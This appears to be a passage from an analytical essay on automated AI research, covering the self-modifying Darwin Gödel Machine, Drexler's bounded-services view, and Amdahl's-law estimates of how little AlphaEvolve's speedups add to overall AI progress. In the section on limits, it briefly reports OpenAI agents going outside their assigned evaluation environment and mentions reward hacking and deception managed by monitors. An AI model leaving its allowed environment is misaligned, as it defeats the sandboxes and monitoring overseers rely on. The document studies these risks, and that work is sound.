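The DGM improved its editing tool to view selected lines and replace short passages instead of whole files. It also began to make several attempts at each task and have a language model choose the best one. These ideas are useful but familiar, and the starting agent was deliberately basic. Its best agent roughly matched the leading human-designed open-source agent for SWE-bench but trailed the best closed-source agents.

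The gain on Polyglot was smaller than it first looked. The winner scored 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, and some of that difference was probably luck.

To test whether self-modification mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. This version improved at first, but its progress soon slowed, and the full DGM overtook it on both benchmarks. This is direct evidence that an agent can benefit from improving the program that makes the changes. But the unchanging agent was the crude one from the start of the search, and a better human-designed agent might have kept up without modifying itself.

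Much of the DGM also stayed fixed. It could not retrain its language model, change the benchmark, or alter the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting future versions rewrite the script that trains the model, which would remove the most important of these restrictions.

The DGM breaks the separation between searcher and product, because each agent it produces can carry out the next round of changes. Its task still came from outside, and its run was limited. It improved itself because that was its assignment, while the agent in the older stories does so to serve an unlimited goal. Drexler had claimed that AI progress does not need self-rewriting programs. The DGM experiment shows that such a program can work, which does not refute him but does make these programs look easier to build than they did in 2019.

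Later systems leave less of the process fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by estimating how productive a whole branch of the family tree will be, and Live-SWE-agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

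### Limits that depend on enforcement

A system given a bounded task may not stay within its bounds. Drexler argues for limits partly on the grounds that a system has no incentive to gather resources if doing its job best means using fewer.

The scores in these searches rarely include a penalty for the computing a search uses. AVO's scoring function measures only whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs, and the evaluator for circle packing scores only the circles. Extra chips could therefore keep raising the score until the deadline. The searches stay within budget because people control the chips.

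That was enough for the older systems, because NASNet's controller could not obtain another GPU. General agents need stronger barriers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents went outside their assigned environment during an evaluation.

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM in isolated environments with strict time limits and restricted network access, and kept a record of every change. They found no sign of harmful behavior, but the agents ran on models far weaker than those of late 2026. They warned that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as security, self-modification could worsen the problem with each generation.

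Drexler accepts that reward hacking and deception are real risks, and treats them as engineering and governance problems that people can manage with monitors and restricted permissions. On this view, a service is bounded only if people build and maintain its boundary. The topics for further study in his 2019 report include the conditions for preventing agent-like behavior from emerging in a collection of services.

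The tests also barely cover how powerful a product may be. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It describes a system that designs and develops its own successor as possible but not inevitable, and says the company has not reached that point. Such a system could have a client, a deadline and a separate product, and so count as a bounded service. But Drexler valued separate products because people can test them before use, and that is much harder for a general model than for a sorting routine. AlphaDev's evaluator could check every possible order of three numbers, but nobody can try every task a general model might be given.

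## How much of AI progress came from automated search

A system can meet all of Drexler's conditions for a service and still contribute little to AI progress. AlphaEvolve made one of Gemini's training kernels 1.23 times as fast, but total training time fell by only 1 percent because the rest of training took as long as before.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, connects the two figures:

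total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of total time the improved part originally took, and s is its speedup factor. Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 percent. If that saving equals 1 percent of all training time, then p = 0.01 / 0.187, so the kernel originally took about 5.3 percent of the total.

Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5 percent. Repeating the speedup on the same kernel would save 0.8 percent, because the kernel now takes up less of the total. The table shows how the total speedup depends on p.

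| Share of total time (p) | Part runs 1.23 times as fast | Part runs twice as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 10 |

The same logic applies to research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, engineering would then make up 35 to 44 percent of the total. Engineering is only part of the labor, developing new algorithms also requires computing power for experiments, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

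### AlphaEvolve's gains as a share of a year

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a model needs to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

AlphaEvolve's two best-documented contributions are the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time and the scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing. Treating both as extra computing for AI gives

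(1 / 0.99) × 1.007 = 1.017

Efficiency gains multiply, so the fair way to compare them is on a logarithmic scale:

log 1.017 / log 6 = 0.0095

The two gains together equal about 1 percent of one year's progress, or three and a half days.

This comparison is only illustrative because its two sides measure different things. The sixfold figure is based on the number of operations a model needs, while AlphaEvolve's kernel does the same multiplication in less time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains why efficiency estimates mostly miss such work. Engineers must work hard just to keep faster chips as busy as the old ones, and the result looks like growth in computing to outsiders. Growth in computing may therefore be the better yardstick. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and AlphaEvolve's gains are 1.2 percent of that growth on the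 same scale.

The scheduling rule also covers all of Google's computing, much of which has nothing to do with AI research. The sixfold rate is uncertain too. An earlier, widely cited estimate of about threefold a year would raise AlphaEvolve's share to 1.6 percent. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the most efficient models and including training after the initial stage. Those rates would lower the share to between 0.4 and 0.6 percent. Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

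### Where the large gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tried to explain an estimate that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most changes, including newer activation functions, made less than a twofold difference each. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

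The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as computation increased. In one comparison, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 computing budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain.

The other large gain came from a better scaling rule. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional computation on larger models and relatively little on more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction contributed a factor of 3.7 and the smaller improvements a further factor of 2.6. Together with the transformer, these gains multiply to about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 percent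 of the 3,360-fold gain and the new scaling rule for 16 percent.

These shares depend on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The experiments also left out changes in training data, which may explain part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models contributed a factor of 3.7. The newer recipes included SwiGLU, which uses the Swish function found by automated search, so Swish is one of the changes behind the factor of 3.7.

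Patel and Han don't conclude that model design was unimportant. Many improvements to models and kernels mainly let developers use more computation without training breaking down or becoming too slow, and they could not measure that benefit in their small experiments. Careful data filtering may also matter less for large models, which can learn from a lot of mediocre text.

Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which follows the initial training on text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, discusses its effect. The following figures are from his article, as reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 predicted text almost equally well, with losses of 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scored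 127 on Anthropic's general index of capability and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o3.

Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. These figures show that algorithms matter a great deal, but they don't show how many of the improvements came from automated search.

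The table lists the main ingredients. The estimates come from different scales and baselines, so multiplying them would be misleading.

| Ingredient | Estimated gain in training efficiency | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer in place of LSTM | 352 times at 2023 scale | People |
| Balance between model size and text | 3.7 times at 2023 scale | People, who fitted curves to many training runs |
| Better data, 2019–2025 | 12 times at small scale | People, partly using trained filters |
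| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | Equivalent to 10 times more pretraining | People |
| Mixture-of-experts | About 2 times | People |
| Swish | Little or nothing beyond the human-designed GELU | Search, after people had designed a version by hand |
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini kernel | 1.01 times | Search |

People designed all the large ingredients. The trained filters are a partial exception because software decides which pages to keep, though people chose the method. Patel and Han cite a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that automated researchers could test new data recipes by training models on them and comparing the results. Searching for better data could therefore bring larger gains than searching for another activation function.

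The small-scale tests that searches rely on may also miss the best ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A search limited to the smaller run would find only the 1.1 improvement. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large models better, and such a search would reject them.

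### Reasons the estimate may be too low

The 1 percent figure doesn't include the months of work that AlphaEvolve saved engineers. Without a good tiling rule, engineers would have to run a separate tuning program whenever the shapes of the matrices changed, which interrupts research. AlphaEvolve's rule works for any shape. Novikov and colleagues say it also frees kernel specialists for harder problems, but they don't estimate how much that is worth.

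Small gains add up when they affect different parts of a system. Twenty separate savings of 1 percent would make training 1.22 times as fast, which is 11 percent of a year's progress at the sixfold rate. By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues had listed several more improvements to Google's infrastructure but had not given a new figure for Gemini's training time. One improvement made Google's Spanner database write 20 percent less extra data to storage, and another helped software take up nearly 9 percent less storage.

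Histories of AI also rarely mention routine tuning. A better learning rate doubled AdamW's speed on Wen and colleagues' small model, a larger gain than most of the individual changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested produced. Automated tuning can find such settings, but nobody would list one as an invention. Good settings can also change which invention seems important. Gundlach and colleagues cite work that found only a small gap between plain gradient descent and Adam on transformers with the right settings, though researchers had long thought gradient descent was much worse.

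Companies also keep many improvements secret. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, with most of the key evidence removed at Anthropic's request. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This suggests that valuable unpublished methods exist, but it isn't evidence that automated search found them.

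Progress has been faster in 2026, which makes older estimates of its sources less reliable. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict code from the company's own codebase. The models' loss on this code has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. That figure probably overstates the change in overall progress, because METR's analysis did not find a similar acceleration in general capability, according to 机器之心.

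At Anthropic, progress in capabilities was twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration there to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below 50 percent, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing for its newly productive researchers. He uses a model in which

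software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI makes researchers four times as productive and computing stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. If computing also grows fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast. Under this formula, unlike Amdahl's law, faster labor can speed up progress without limit, but each further gain in labor speeds it up less than proportionally.

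Both shares cover all the ways AI helps researchers, including ordinary programming and debugging. Automated search can account for only part of either one.

### Reasons the estimate may be too high

The calculation counts what the searches saved but ignores what they cost. A search pays for itself in computing only if

search cost < fraction saved × computing used by all the runs that benefit

If a search result saves 1 percent of the computing in later training runs, those runs must use at least 100 times as much computing as the search for it to break even. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much computing the kernel search used. If it had run 2,000 tests of 100 hours each, it would have used 200,000 hours and broken even after 20 million hours of training.

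A single large training run could be enough. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million chip-hours on chips that have a peak speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second and reach 40 percent of it in practice. One percent of that is 350,000 chip-hours. Timing one kernel surely takes far less than 100 hours, so the real search probably used much less compute than this example.

Other searches look less worthwhile. Training VeLO took 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours. An optimizer that cut training compute by 10 percent would have to be applied to 29 million TPU-hours of training to save that much. VeLO did worse than standard optimizers on large models, so it could hardly make up the difference on the runs that use most of the compute.

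Engineers would also have had some of the improvements, such as the simpler TPU circuit and Swish, without a search. Even when a search finds an improvement first, it may deserve credit only for the head start. If a search finds a kernel rule that Google uses for two years, and engineers would have found an equally good one six months later, the search accounts for a quarter of the saving.

Counting both the engineers' saved time and the 1 percent cut in training time for as long as Google uses the rule would count part of AlphaEvolve's benefit twice. If the engineers would eventually have written an equally good rule, AlphaEvolve saved them months of work but gave Google only a few months of faster training. If they would never have found one, the 1 percent counts for as long as the rule is in use, but AlphaEvolve did not save them the work of finding it.

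The calculation also leaves out failed searches. Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering problems at Google on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, but they don't say how many others Google tried. If all searches cost the same and only one in five led to something useful, each useful result would cost as much as five searches.

### The feedback loop

Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's current gains for its own infrastructure and language models "moderate", and say the feedback loops for improving its next version take months.

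The kernel makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but not better at writing programs unless Google puts the savings into improving it. AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model, as the experiments with a smaller one showed. But only a small part of Gemini's improvement comes from AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve gains far more from general progress in AI than from its own discoveries.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of this feedback. If all of AlphaEvolve's 1.7 percent gain went into research computing, software progress would be about 0.8 percent faster. After a year at the sixfold rate, Google's algorithms would be about 1.4 percent more efficient than they would otherwise be. That is nearly as large as the original gain, but buying 1.7 percent more chips would have the same effect. The calculation assumes that improvements don't become harder to find.

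Training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve produces would be a more direct form of feedback, but the kernel result does not test it. Novikov and colleagues call such training a natural next step and expect it to improve the next AlphaEvolve as well.

Training compute might also limit the feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only models trained with enough compute to use them. Automated research could then produce much better algorithms, but their full benefit would come only with larger training runs.

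Davidson agrees that this would weaken the loop, but expects the effect to be small. His argument depends on how companies measure progress, and Gundlach and colleagues show that measured progress depends heavily on the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. But the series stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so by that measure there is no progress. The apparent progress against the LSTM comes from growth in computing, not new ideas.

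Davidson guesses that AI companies compare new algorithms with those from a few months earlier. Computing budgets change little in that time, so most of the measured gain would come from new ideas and could continue without larger training runs. He wants companies to publish the data needed to check this.

Even if individual training runs don't need to grow, the research behind them still uses a lot of computing. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, but he calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. O'Shei points out that faster engineers can prepare tests in hours instead of days, but each test still needs time on a cluster.
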